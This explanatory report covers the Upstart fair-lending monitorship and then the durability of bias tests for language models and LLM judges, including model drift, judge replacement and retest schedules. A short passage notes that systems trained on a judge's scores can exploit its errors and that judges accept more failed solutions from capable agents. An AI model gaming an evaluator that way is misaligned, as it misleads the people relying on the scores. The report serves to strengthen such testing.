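The monitor searched for an alternative only if a ratio was below 0.90 and the gap was statistically significant. Both conditions hold here. It would take another 20 approvals for Black applicants to bring the ratio up to 0.90, and the gap of 6 percentage points is about 2.8 standard errors.

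Under the 0.80 threshold from US employment guidelines, this lender would not have to search for a fairer model. Relman Colfax chose a stricter threshold and explained why in its 2021 report. A hiring test is often hard to validate, and it can be difficult to know whether a different test would work as well or reduce the disparity, so there is a case for acting only on large gaps. With an automated credit model, a developer can change the inputs, retrain, and measure the effect on accuracy and on each group's approvals. Smaller gaps justify a search here because it is easier and its results are more reliable. The firm added that many lenders already used a 0.90 threshold internally.

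A threshold also stops trivial side effects from blocking a large improvement. In the monitor's hypothetical example, an alternative model raises the ratio for Black applicants from 0.68 to 0.88 and lowers the ratio for women from 0.99 to 0.98. A rule against any statistically significant worsening could reject this model. A threshold of 0.90 would allow the small change for women.

The monitor deliberately did not adjust the approval rates for credit history or other ordinary lending criteria. These criteria can themselves cause the disparity, and a model that uses them differently might be just as accurate. A ratio below 0.90 is therefore only a reason to search for alternative models.

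Approval rates alone can also miss unequal treatment. Upstart's model converts predicted risk into an interest rate, and the platform turns an applicant down if that rate exceeds every eligible lender's maximum. High-risk applicants whom a lender with a low maximum would reject can get loans from a lender with a high maximum, but at higher interest rates. The monitor therefore also compared average interest rates, with a trigger set at a difference of 0.30 standard deviations.

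Lenders outside the mortgage market usually don't know an applicant's race, so the monitor used estimates based on surname and address. Someone with an estimated 50% chance of being Black and a 50% chance of being White counted as half a person in each group. The estimates were too unreliable to test the results for Native American or multiracial applicants.

In all three quarters tested in 2021 and 2022, Black applicants were the only tested group with a ratio below 0.90. Differences in interest rates stayed below the trigger. The public reports leave out the exact ratios to protect Upstart's commercial information, so readers can't tell whether the figure for Black applicants was closer to 0.89 or 0.60.

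### Conditions for an acceptable alternative

The monitor next looked for a model that would narrow the gap. A program tried many subsets of Upstart's existing variables and adjusted the training settings. It retrained the model each time and measured its accuracy and its effect on each group. Such a search can succeed because, as D'Amour and colleagues showed, models with nearly equal accuracy on data like their training data can behave differently in other ways. None of the candidate models used race to score applicants, and the monitor used estimated race only to compare the models' effects.

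It would recommend a candidate only if it met five conditions:

- Its performance was not meaningfully worse than that of the existing model, called the baseline.
- It passed the ordinary validation checks for a credit model.
- It did not create a new statistically significant disparity, with a ratio below 0.90, for another group.
- It did not significantly worsen any such disparity that another group already faced.
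- It did not become meaningfully less accurate for another group.

The last three conditions checked whether a fix for one group had moved the bias to another. The improvement had to be statistically significant but could be any size. The monitor knew of no court or agency that had let a lender reject a better alternative just because the gain was small.

### Two fairer candidates

Upstart judges its model by a confidential error metric that combines mistakes in predicting default and early repayment. Most candidate models increased the error too much or didn't improve approvals enough, but the monitor examined two closely. The table compares them with the baseline.

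| | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Error metric | 4.8 points higher | 15.3 points higher |
| Ratios for Black and Hispanic applicants | Improve | Improve more |
| Loan offers that applicants accept | 3.7% more | 10.5% more |
| Expected profit for banks and investors | 3.6% lower | 12.2% lower |
| Their annual rate of return | 0.45 percentage points lower | 1.27 percentage points lower |

Model 4 would have brought every tested group's ratio to at least 0.90, which implies that Model 2 would not. Upstart would have earned more fees with either model because more people would have taken loans. The banks and investors would have borne the direct losses, but Upstart could have suffered later if they had taken their money elsewhere.

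The profit figures are biased against the alternatives. To calculate them, the monitor had to assume the baseline's predictions were correct, so any loan the baseline rated too risky counted as bad. In a check on borrowers from 2017 and early 2018, all three models predicted too many defaults, and Model 4 overpredicted the least.

### Two ways to compare accuracy

The monitor and Upstart disagreed about whether an error 4.8 points higher was "meaningfully worse". Both started from cross-validation, which splits past loans into equal parts, trains a model on all but one part, and tests it on the part left out. It repeats this until every part has been left out once, then averages the results.

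The monitor looked at how much the baseline's error varied across five parts of the data. The average error had a standard error of 10 points, so on similar data it would be within 10 points of the reported figure about 68% of the time. The monitor accepted any alternative whose average error was also within that range, which included Model 2 but not Model 4. The 95% range of 20 points would have included both, but the monitor chose the narrower range because an alternative's performance is uncertain too.

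To compare two models, Upstart trains and tests both on identical parts of the data, calculates at least 15 differences in error, and tests whether their average differs from zero. It uses this method for its own updates and wanted to judge fairer alternatives the same way.

The same pair of models can pass one test and fail the other, as these invented errors show.

| Part of the data | Baseline | Alternative A | Difference | Alternative B | Difference |
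|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 470 | 474 | +4 | 510 | +40 |
| 2 | 490 | 496 | +6 | 470 | −20 |
| 3 | 500 | 505 | +5 | 530 | +30 |
| 4 | 510 | 514 | +4 | 500 | −10 |
| 5 | 530 | 536 | +6 | 550 | +20 |
| Average | 500 | 505 | +5 | 512 | +12 |

The baseline's average has a standard error of 10, as in the real case, so the monitor's range runs from 490 to 510. Alternative A passes because its average of 505 is within that range. In the direct comparison, it is worse than the baseline on every part, by almost the same amount each time. The average difference of 5 points has a standard error of about 0.4, so it is very unlikely to be chance, and Alternative A fails.

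Alternative B gets the opposite results. At 512, it is outside the monitor's range, but the direct comparison finds no significant loss because its differences vary so much that their average has a standard error of about 12. A lender that treats "no significant loss" as equal performance would pass Alternative B even though its average error is higher than Alternative A's.

### Upstart's best case

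The monitor's range mostly reflects differences between batches of borrowers. Some batches are harder to predict, which raises both models' error. In the example, part 5 adds 30 points to the baseline's error and 31 to Alternative A's. A lender that accepts the risk of an occasional bad batch hasn't agreed to use a model that is 5 points worse on every batch. Comparing the models on the same data removes the shared variation and isolates the accuracy the lender would lose by switching.

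The width of the range also depends on how the tester measures it. Relman Colfax calculated that using 15 results instead of five would have narrowed it from 10 points to about 5. That would have halved the allowance even though nothing about the lender's business had changed, and Model 2 would only just have passed. The firm thought 5 points was probably too narrow, because the 15 results would not have been independent. Lakens's rule of basing the pass mark on the sample size has the same weakness.

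An alternative that passes the monitor's test can still be a riskier choice than the baseline. If each model's average error is normally distributed with a standard error of 10, the chance of staying below the top of the baseline's range is 84% for the baseline, 70% for Model 2 and 30% for Model 4. A model exactly at the limit would have a 50% chance.

Upstart argued that its business depends on offering the most accurate predictions possible, because the banks and investors that supply its capital are highly sensitive to accuracy. Its conduct supports its claim that small differences matter. It normally updates its model only if the average error falls by at least 1 point, a gain it considers large enough to justify the cost, and a loss of 4.8 points is substantial by that standard.

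### The monitor's best case

A direct comparison can find a statistically significant loss of accuracy that is too small to matter. The baseline model also has an advantage when models are compared on its own error metric, because its developers built it to score well on that metric. Relman Colfax's final report, *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), notes that some research questions whether fairness must reduce accuracy, but says that a measured drop is common in the firm's experience. If a lender rejects every alternative with a measured drop, it will rarely or never adopt one, and the search for alternatives becomes "window-dressing".

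An experiment with later data suggested that a measured drop in accuracy might not last. The monitor trained a baseline model and a fairer alternative on Upstart loans from before December 2018. On other loans from the same period, the alternative's error was 8.9 points higher than the baseline's. On loans from the first quarter of 2019, it was only 0.4 points higher, and the alternative did better than the baseline on two of the five parts of those data. Upstart's direct method would probably have found no clear difference between the two models on the 2019 loans.

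This test is the best evidence against Upstart's position because it uses new borrowers, as actual lending would. But it covers one pair of models and one quarter, and neither model was Upstart's full system. The monitor had also used data up to early 2021 to decide which variables to remove, so the alternative model benefited from some information about the later loans. The monitor couldn't tell whether this affected the result.

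Model 2's loss of accuracy also seems to have had little to do with borrowers who can't repay. When the monitor looked only at predictions of default, Model 2 and the baseline performed almost identically at every level of risk. Most of Model 2's extra error therefore probably came from predicting early repayment, which matters to investors but doesn't mean that borrowers would end up with debt they can't afford. Model 4 raised more concern because it missed more of the people who did default, although it was right more often when it predicted a default.

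The accuracy figures cover only people whom Upstart had approved and who had taken the loan. If an earlier model wrongly rejected reliable borrowers, nobody knows how they would have repaid, so the figures don't measure a new model's ability to recognize them. A less discriminatory model could make the most difference for these people.

The legal standard also left room for the monitor's approach. Under the official commentary on the lending rule then in force, the test was whether the business need could "reasonably be achieved as well" by less harmful means. Some courts required the alternative to be "equally effective", while others required only that it serve the lender's legitimate needs. The monitor knew of no case about a comparable pair of models and accepted that a court might side with Upstart.

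### A limit on the loss itself

Upstart had the better way of measuring the loss, and the monitor was right that the loss has to be large enough to matter. A non-inferiority test would have combined the two. In the invented example, the 95% interval for Alternative A's loss is roughly 3.8 to 6.2 points. It would pass if the lender had decided to accept a loss of 7 points and fail if the limit were 3. With a limit of 5, the verdict would be "insufficient information". (Results from cross-validation aren't fully independent, so the true interval would be somewhat wider.)

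A lender can base the accuracy loss it allows in a fairer model on the losses it accepts elsewhere. According to Relman Colfax, some lenders keep using a model as long as a standard accuracy measure falls by no more than 5% between development and later data, and they apply the same limit to fairer alternatives. A lender that accepts a loss as a model ages can't easily argue that an equal loss is too much for a fairer model. The same reasoning can favor the lender, as Upstart's 1-point rule for updates shows.

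The tester should also measure the fairer model's loss of accuracy on loans made after the training data end. If that loss shrinks as much as it did in the monitor's experiment, the model might meet even a strict pass mark.

### How the monitoring ended

Upstart replaced its model before the monitor had finished the analysis. The monitor concluded that it would probably have recommended Model 2, but saw no point in asking Upstart to adopt a version of an outdated model. Instead, it asked Upstart to apply the method to future updates. Because of the replacement, the monitor never checked whether Model 2 met the fifth condition, on accuracy for other groups.

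In the final report, Relman Colfax wrote that Upstart had adopted nearly all its recommendations. The company improved the disparate impact tests it runs before every model update, used 0.90 as the trigger for seeking an alternative model, and accepted the monitor's other conditions for an alternative. It also began testing whether its variables stand in for protected attributes. For example, it strengthened a policy that treats all values beyond a certain point alike, so the model can't use the year of someone's degree to single out older applicants.

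But Upstart rejected the 10-point range and the reasoning behind it, and the parties couldn't agree on another standard. In a joint statement it published, Upstart said the monitor's proposal would "unacceptably compromise the accuracy" of its models.

Upstart offered its own search method, adversarial debiasing. A second model checks the lending model's results for disparities, and its feedback steers the lending model's training toward smaller disparities while preserving accuracy. This could be more efficient than trying thousands of combinations of variables. The company said its approach could substantially reduce disparities even with its stricter accuracy standard, but the monitor did not validate the technique or the claim.

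Upstart also planned to use the new method for reducing disparate impact only when a ratio fell below 0.80, citing operating costs. Between 0.80 and 0.90, it would generally use an older method. The monitor recommended using the new method, which is more powerful, whenever a ratio was below 0.90. Otherwise, the threshold for using it would still be 0.80, even though the company has formally adopted 0.90.

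Upstart separately checks whether its model overestimates the risk of default for a protected group. A model can pass this check and still approve that group less often, because the two measures capture different things, as they did in Amsterdam. Upstart agreed to search for alternatives in that case too.

### US lending rules in late 2026

The federal rule behind the three steps has changed since the monitoring ended. On April 22, 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) published a rule that removes disparate impact from Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The rule took effect on July 21, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* explains that the deleted text dated from 1977 and that the change follows an April 2025 presidential order telling agencies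 to stop using disparate impact.

Federal enforcement had already been shrinking. The CFPB told Congress in the spring that it no longer used disparate impact in supervision or enforcement and was looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission also stopped enforcing disparate impact claims in August, according to Berry's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (2026).

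Intentional discrimination in lending remains illegal. The new rule also doesn't change the Fair Housing Act. That act covers home loans, and the Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that it allows disparate impact claims. For other loans, it is unclear whether courts will accept the CFPB's reading of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, as Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* points out.

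Two lawsuits challenge the rule. The plaintiffs in the first argue, in a complaint dated May 27, that the rule contradicts fifty years of consistent interpretation (National Fair Housing Alliance, *NFHA et al v. CFPB et al*, 2026). Public Citizen's *National Fair Housing Alliance v. CFPB* lists BLDS among the plaintiffs and Relman Colfax among their lawyers. Both firms worked on the Upstart monitoring and have a professional interest in this kind of testing, which matters when reading the monitoring reports. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed the second suit on October 29, with the Legal Defense Fund among their lawyers (Rouzer, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, 2026).

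The rule also restricts special purpose credit programs, which offer credit on better terms to disadvantaged groups. Upstart had proposed one during the monitoring, with lower interest rates for applicants from certain neighborhoods, but the monitor and the two advocacy groups declined to help design or endorse it. A lender that would rather offer such a program than use a less accurate model now has to check whether the rule's new conditions allow it.

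States can still set their own requirements. New Jersey has adopted a disparate impact rule, and the Mortgage Bankers Association has asked a federal court to strike it down. Romero (2026) reports in *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule* that the association argues the rule pushes lenders toward race-conscious choices. A similar objection could apply to searches like the monitor's because the people choosing between the candidate models compared their effects by race, even though the models never used an applicant's race.

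## How long a test result stays valid

Upstart replaced its credit model before the monitor had finished testing it. Even a finished test applies only to the model, prompt and kind of input tested, and any of these can change.

| What changes | Why the old result may no longer hold |
|---|---|
| The model | A new version can have different biases |
| The prompt or rubric | The same model can respond differently to new instructions |
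| The people or texts it scores | Amsterdam's model passed a retest on old applications and failed on new ones |
| Answers trained against the score | Training can produce answers that exploit errors absent from the test items |

People who use a commercial model may not notice the first kind of change, because the provider can make it without telling them.

### The same model name a year later

Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, tested how long a bias measurement lasts. Language models from five providers read a startup pitch and a founder's profile, then decided whether to invest and how much. Within each comparison, the pitch stayed the same and the founders differed only in gender, origin and university, which was either elite (Harvard, Oxford or Tsinghua) or not (Utah, Sussex or the Harbin Institute of Technology). Facchini ran the test in September 2025, a year later, and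 five weeks after that, making 248,400 calls in total.

Of the four models from 2025, only GPT-4.1 was still available under the same name in 2026, and Facchini sent it exactly the same prompts. The table gives some of the effects as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' average investments divided by the standard deviation of the amounts. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect.

| Feature | September 2025 | September 2026 | October 2026 |
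|---|---|---|---|
| Elite university | +0.47 | +0.37 | +0.38 |
| Female founder | +0.18 | +0.22 | +0.18 |
| French name (compared with White American) | +0.30 | 0.00 | +0.07 |
| Chinese university (compared with US) | −0.24 | −0.10 | −0.03 |
| British university (compared with US) | −0.14 | −0.03 | −0.05 |

The preference for elite universities shrank by about a fifth, and the preference for French names disappeared. The nine effects Facchini tracked differed between the two years in a joint test (p = 0.005), but no single change was statistically significant after the Holm correction when the analysis treated the 36 founder names as the independent units. With only 36 names, a joint test can also give too small a p-value, so these results are reasonable but not conclusive evidence of a change.

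The cause of the change in output is unknown. OpenAI says in its documentation that it changes its infrastructure a few times a year, which can alter a model's output, but it gives no dates. The 2025 responses also don't record which model answered, so Facchini infers it from the code that sent the requests.

### What the successors kept

Facchini also compared each older model with its successor from the same provider. Facchini does not call the preference for elite degrees unfair, because an investor might have good reasons to value them. Comparing that preference across models can still show whether an old measurement describes a new model.

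| Provider | Models | Elite preference (d) | Gap in average investment (euros) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 → GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.37 → 0.34 | 12,966 → 24,987 |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash → 3.7 Flash | 0.42 → 0.41 | 32,141 → 21,051 |
| DeepSeek | V3.1 → V4 Pro | 0.24 → 0.77 | 31,421 → 75,055 |
| Mistral | Large 2411 → Large 2512 | 0.23 → 0.51 | 24,084 → 19,691 |

All 16 test runs on the original pitch showed the preference. With six different pitches and six models, it was statistically significant in 33 of 36 combinations. A bias found in one model is therefore worth testing for in its successor, but testers have to measure the size of the bias again.

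Whether bias appears to have grown or shrunk can also depend on the measure. Mistral's d more than doubled while its gap in euros shrank, because the successor's investments varied much less overall.

In DeepSeek, the gap in how often founders got funding grew from 7 to 33 percentage points, while the gap in the amounts given to funded founders fell from 30,435 to 9,403 euros. Someone who retested only the amounts would have concluded that most of the bias was gone.

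Only the OpenAI models were compared on the same day. The other pairs combine a change of model with a year's delay, so either could explain a difference. Only DeepSeek's change in the elite preference remained statistically significant after correction across all the comparisons. But the overall pattern of effects differed in all four pairs, which matters more than the cause to someone who still relies on the old audit.

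Results can also change within weeks. Claude Fable 5.1's elite preference rose from 0.71 to 0.88 between September and October 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol's fell from 0.34 to 0.17, but it had also risen from 0.27 to 0.42 between the two halves of a single run. Facchini repeated the test only once for each model, which isn't enough to distinguish a lasting change from normal variation between runs. A tester should repeat the test on several days before approving a model, to see how much its results normally vary.

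### How much warning providers give

Facchini read the providers' public documents and contracts in October 2026 and compared the notice the providers promised with what happened to the models in the study.

| Provider | Minimum notice in its documentation | Notice in practice |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months | 3 months for GPT-4.1 |
| Mistral | 6 months | 3 months for Large 2411 |
| Anthropic | 60 days | Claude Fable 5.1 still available |
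| Google | None for stable versions | About 3.5 months for Gemini 2.0 Flash |
| Together AI (host of DeepSeek) | 2 to 3 weeks | Only the removal date is known |

OpenAI's policy allows shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons, but the company gave no reason in this case. None of the contracts guarantees that a particular model will stay the same, and providers can edit the documentation that contains the notice periods.

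When a provider redirects requests to a different model, the change is easier to miss than when it retires a model. On October 8, 2026, Google began answering requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash with Gemini 3.8 Flash and disclosed the change in a changelog but not in the model's responses. An organization that runs an open-weight model on its own hardware avoids this problem because it decides when the model changes.

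### Replacing one AI judge with another

A newer judge isn't always a better one. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, compared four sizes of Qwen3 and four successive releases of MiniMax M2. Only two of the 18 comparisons between neighboring versions showed a significant gain after the Holm correction. Both came from replacing the smallest Qwen3 model (1.7 billion parameters) with the 4-billion version, which raised accuracy on LLMBar from 46.3% to 61.7%. No MiniMax release differed from its predecessor by more than 2.2 percentage points.

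The stronger judges were less biased, but they still showed some bias. Swapping the order of two answers changed 32% of the smallest Qwen judge's verdicts and 12 to 15% of the MiniMax judges'. The measured bias toward padded answers fell from 54.7% to about 13%. The newest MiniMax release still changed 14.7% of its verdicts after a swap, although some of those flips may be random.

Position bias may be fading. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) found none in five language-model judges from 2026, but all five had a length bias. A retest should check for both biases, since a new judge may still have position bias.

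A jury of several judges can amplify a bias they share and may add little accuracy. When Yang and colleagues took five votes instead of one from the smallest Qwen model, accuracy rose only from 46.3% to 48.2%, and the votes mostly repeated the same mistakes.

Suppose a judge is right 80% of the time. A majority of three independent votes would be right 89.6% of the time. If the votes' errors have a correlation of 0.7, roughly the level in the MiniMax judges, the formula used by Yang and colleagues gives only 80.5%. The formula assumes that some items are so hard that nearly every vote on them is wrong, and its predictions were within 2 points of the observed accuracy.

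Mixing judges from different developers doesn't fully solve this. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that nine judges from seven model families were worth only about 2.2 independent votes. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), no jury clearly beat the best single judge.

### Running old and new versions side by side

The safest way to replace a judge is to have the old and new versions score the same items before using the new one for real decisions. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, did this with research proposals and found three kinds of change, each needing a different response.

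| Change | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Scores mainly shift up or down | Qwen 3.6 scored proposals about 0.3 standard deviations higher than Qwen 3.5 | Adjust the scale or cut-off using items that both versions scored |
| The ranking changes | Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 on weak proposals and more lenient on strong ones | Rescore everything or keep the old judge |
| The judge stops telling items apart | Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of proposals the same score | Don't use the new judge |

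Mistral's new version scored more leniently, and its scores varied less. Comparing average scores would have shown only the leniency. Rewording the prompt restored some of the variation, so a new model may need a new prompt, and the new combination of model and prompt then needs its own test.

Zhang and Yang propose a small comparison test of about 200 calls, using items of known good and bad quality as well as ordinary ones. The test can reveal the kind of change but may underestimate its size. When GPT-5.5 replaced GPT-5.4, 12.5% of the items in the small test crossed the cut-off, compared with 33% of the full set. Zhang and Yang chose their thresholds after seeing much of the data, so these need testing on more model changes.

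Each version of the model should score some items twice to measure how often the outcome changes on a rerun. In *Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026), GPT-4.1 compared answers to 500 prompts. Rerunning the default set-up changed the outcome on 21.2% of them, although the overall score moved by only about one point. Instructions that put more emphasis on accuracy changed the outcome on 6.7 percentage points more prompts than the average rerun did, while the overall score barely moved.

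### When only the answers change

Fixed test items can show whether a judge has changed, but *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) points out that they can't show how well it handles a new system's answers. Li compared judges' verdicts on coding agents' work with the results of running the code. Although the judges stayed the same, they were more likely to accept a failed solution as correct when it came from a more capable agent.

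In this invented example, two agents each solve half of their tasks, and the judge accepts 90% of their correct solutions.

| | Old agent | New agent |
|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 50% | 50% |
| Wrong solutions accepted | 20% | 30% |
| Success rate according to the judge | 55% | 60% |

The judge's scores show a 5-point improvement that doesn't exist. Correcting the new agent's rate with the old agent's error rates increases this false improvement to 7 points, because the correction gives the right answer of 50% for the old agent but (60 − 20) ÷ (90 − 20) = 57% for the new one.

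The tester should have people, or a reliable program, check a sample of the new system's answers. This is especially important if developers trained the system on the judge's scores.

### What to record and when to retest

With a useful record, someone else can repeat the test and knows when to do so. Suppose a new prompt has finally passed both tests in the padding example.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
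| Scoring model | Exact version requested, version name returned with each verdict, and settings |
| Prompt | Full text, including the rubric and any examples |
| Items | 1,200 answers, plain and padded, and 960 pairs with a known better answer, all from English customer questions |
| Procedure | One run per item, with full responses saved and unreadable ones counted separately |
| Pass marks | Padding effect below 5 points in either direction; accuracy loss below 3 points |
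| Results | Padding effect 1 point (90% interval −1 to 3); accuracy loss 1 point (95% interval −0.5 to 2.5) |
| Date | November 20, 2026 |
| Approved use | Comparing finished answers, but not training |

Details of the test procedure can affect the result. In another experiment by Yang and colleagues, accuracy rose by up to 32 points after judges debated their verdicts. But the program had counted unreadable first verdicts as votes for answer A and hadn't saved the responses, so nobody can tell how much of the gain came from the debate.

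The record should also list the events that require a retest.

| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| The provider announces a retirement or redirect, or the returned version name changes | Test the old and new versions side by side |
| Someone changes the prompt, rubric, cut-off or the code that reads verdicts | Repeat the bias and accuracy tests |
| The model starts scoring a new population, language or subject | Build and label items from the new inputs |
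| Developers change the system that produces the answers, or train it on the score | Check a sample of its new answers, including for bias substitution |
| A developer sees the secret items | Replace them before the next retest |

Some changes are unannounced, so the tester should also run a small fixed set of items on a regular schedule. If a result falls outside the range seen in repeated runs before approval, the tester should repeat the full test.

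### Keeping some items secret

Public test items can become familiar to later models. Zhang and Yang found that Qwen 3.6 could identify 29% of their proposals, compared with 12% for Qwen 3.5. This is a good reason to keep some items private, although it doesn't prove that the proposals were in the training data.

Someone outside the development team can hold the batches reserved for later retests. Once developers have seen a batch, it becomes part of the ordinary test set and a new batch replaces it. Testing a commercial model also reveals the items to its provider, so the tester should check whether the provider may keep them or use them for training.

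Both versions of the model have to score the new batch before the provider retires the old version, so the tester needs the batch ready when the provider announces the retirement.

### What the rules require in late 2026

New York City's Local Law 144 requires a bias audit before an employer can use an automated hiring tool, according to *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a guide from NYC DCWP, the city department that enforces the law. The audit must be no more than a year old, and the employer must publish it, according to Jones Day's *New York City Releases Final Rules on Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023). A yearly limit is simple to check, but a provider can replace the model behind a hiring tool several times within a year. Facchini recommends requiring new audits when the model changes instead of every year.

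Compliance with even the yearly rule is doubtful. The state comptroller examined the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the comptroller's team reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, while the city had found one. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the department promised to adopt most of the comptroller's recommendations. In *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), WilmerHale expects the department to enforce its rules more aggressively in general.

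In the European Union, the AI Act's main duties for high-risk systems in areas such as hiring, education and credit will now apply from December 2, 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* and National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), cites late technical standards as one reason for the delay.

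Providers of high-risk systems will have to look for harmful biases and correct them. Facchini notes that they must also monitor a system throughout its lifetime, even if another company controls the language model inside it. In Facchini's reading, the Act doesn't require that company to give notice before changing the model, so the system's provider would have to negotiate for notice in its contract.

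The amendment also makes some tests easier to run. Comparing error rates between groups often requires sensitive data, such as ethnicity. The Act already let providers of high-risk systems process such data to detect and correct bias, under strict safeguards. The amendment extends this permission to organizations that use those systems and to providers and users of other AI systems, where the processing is strictly necessary.
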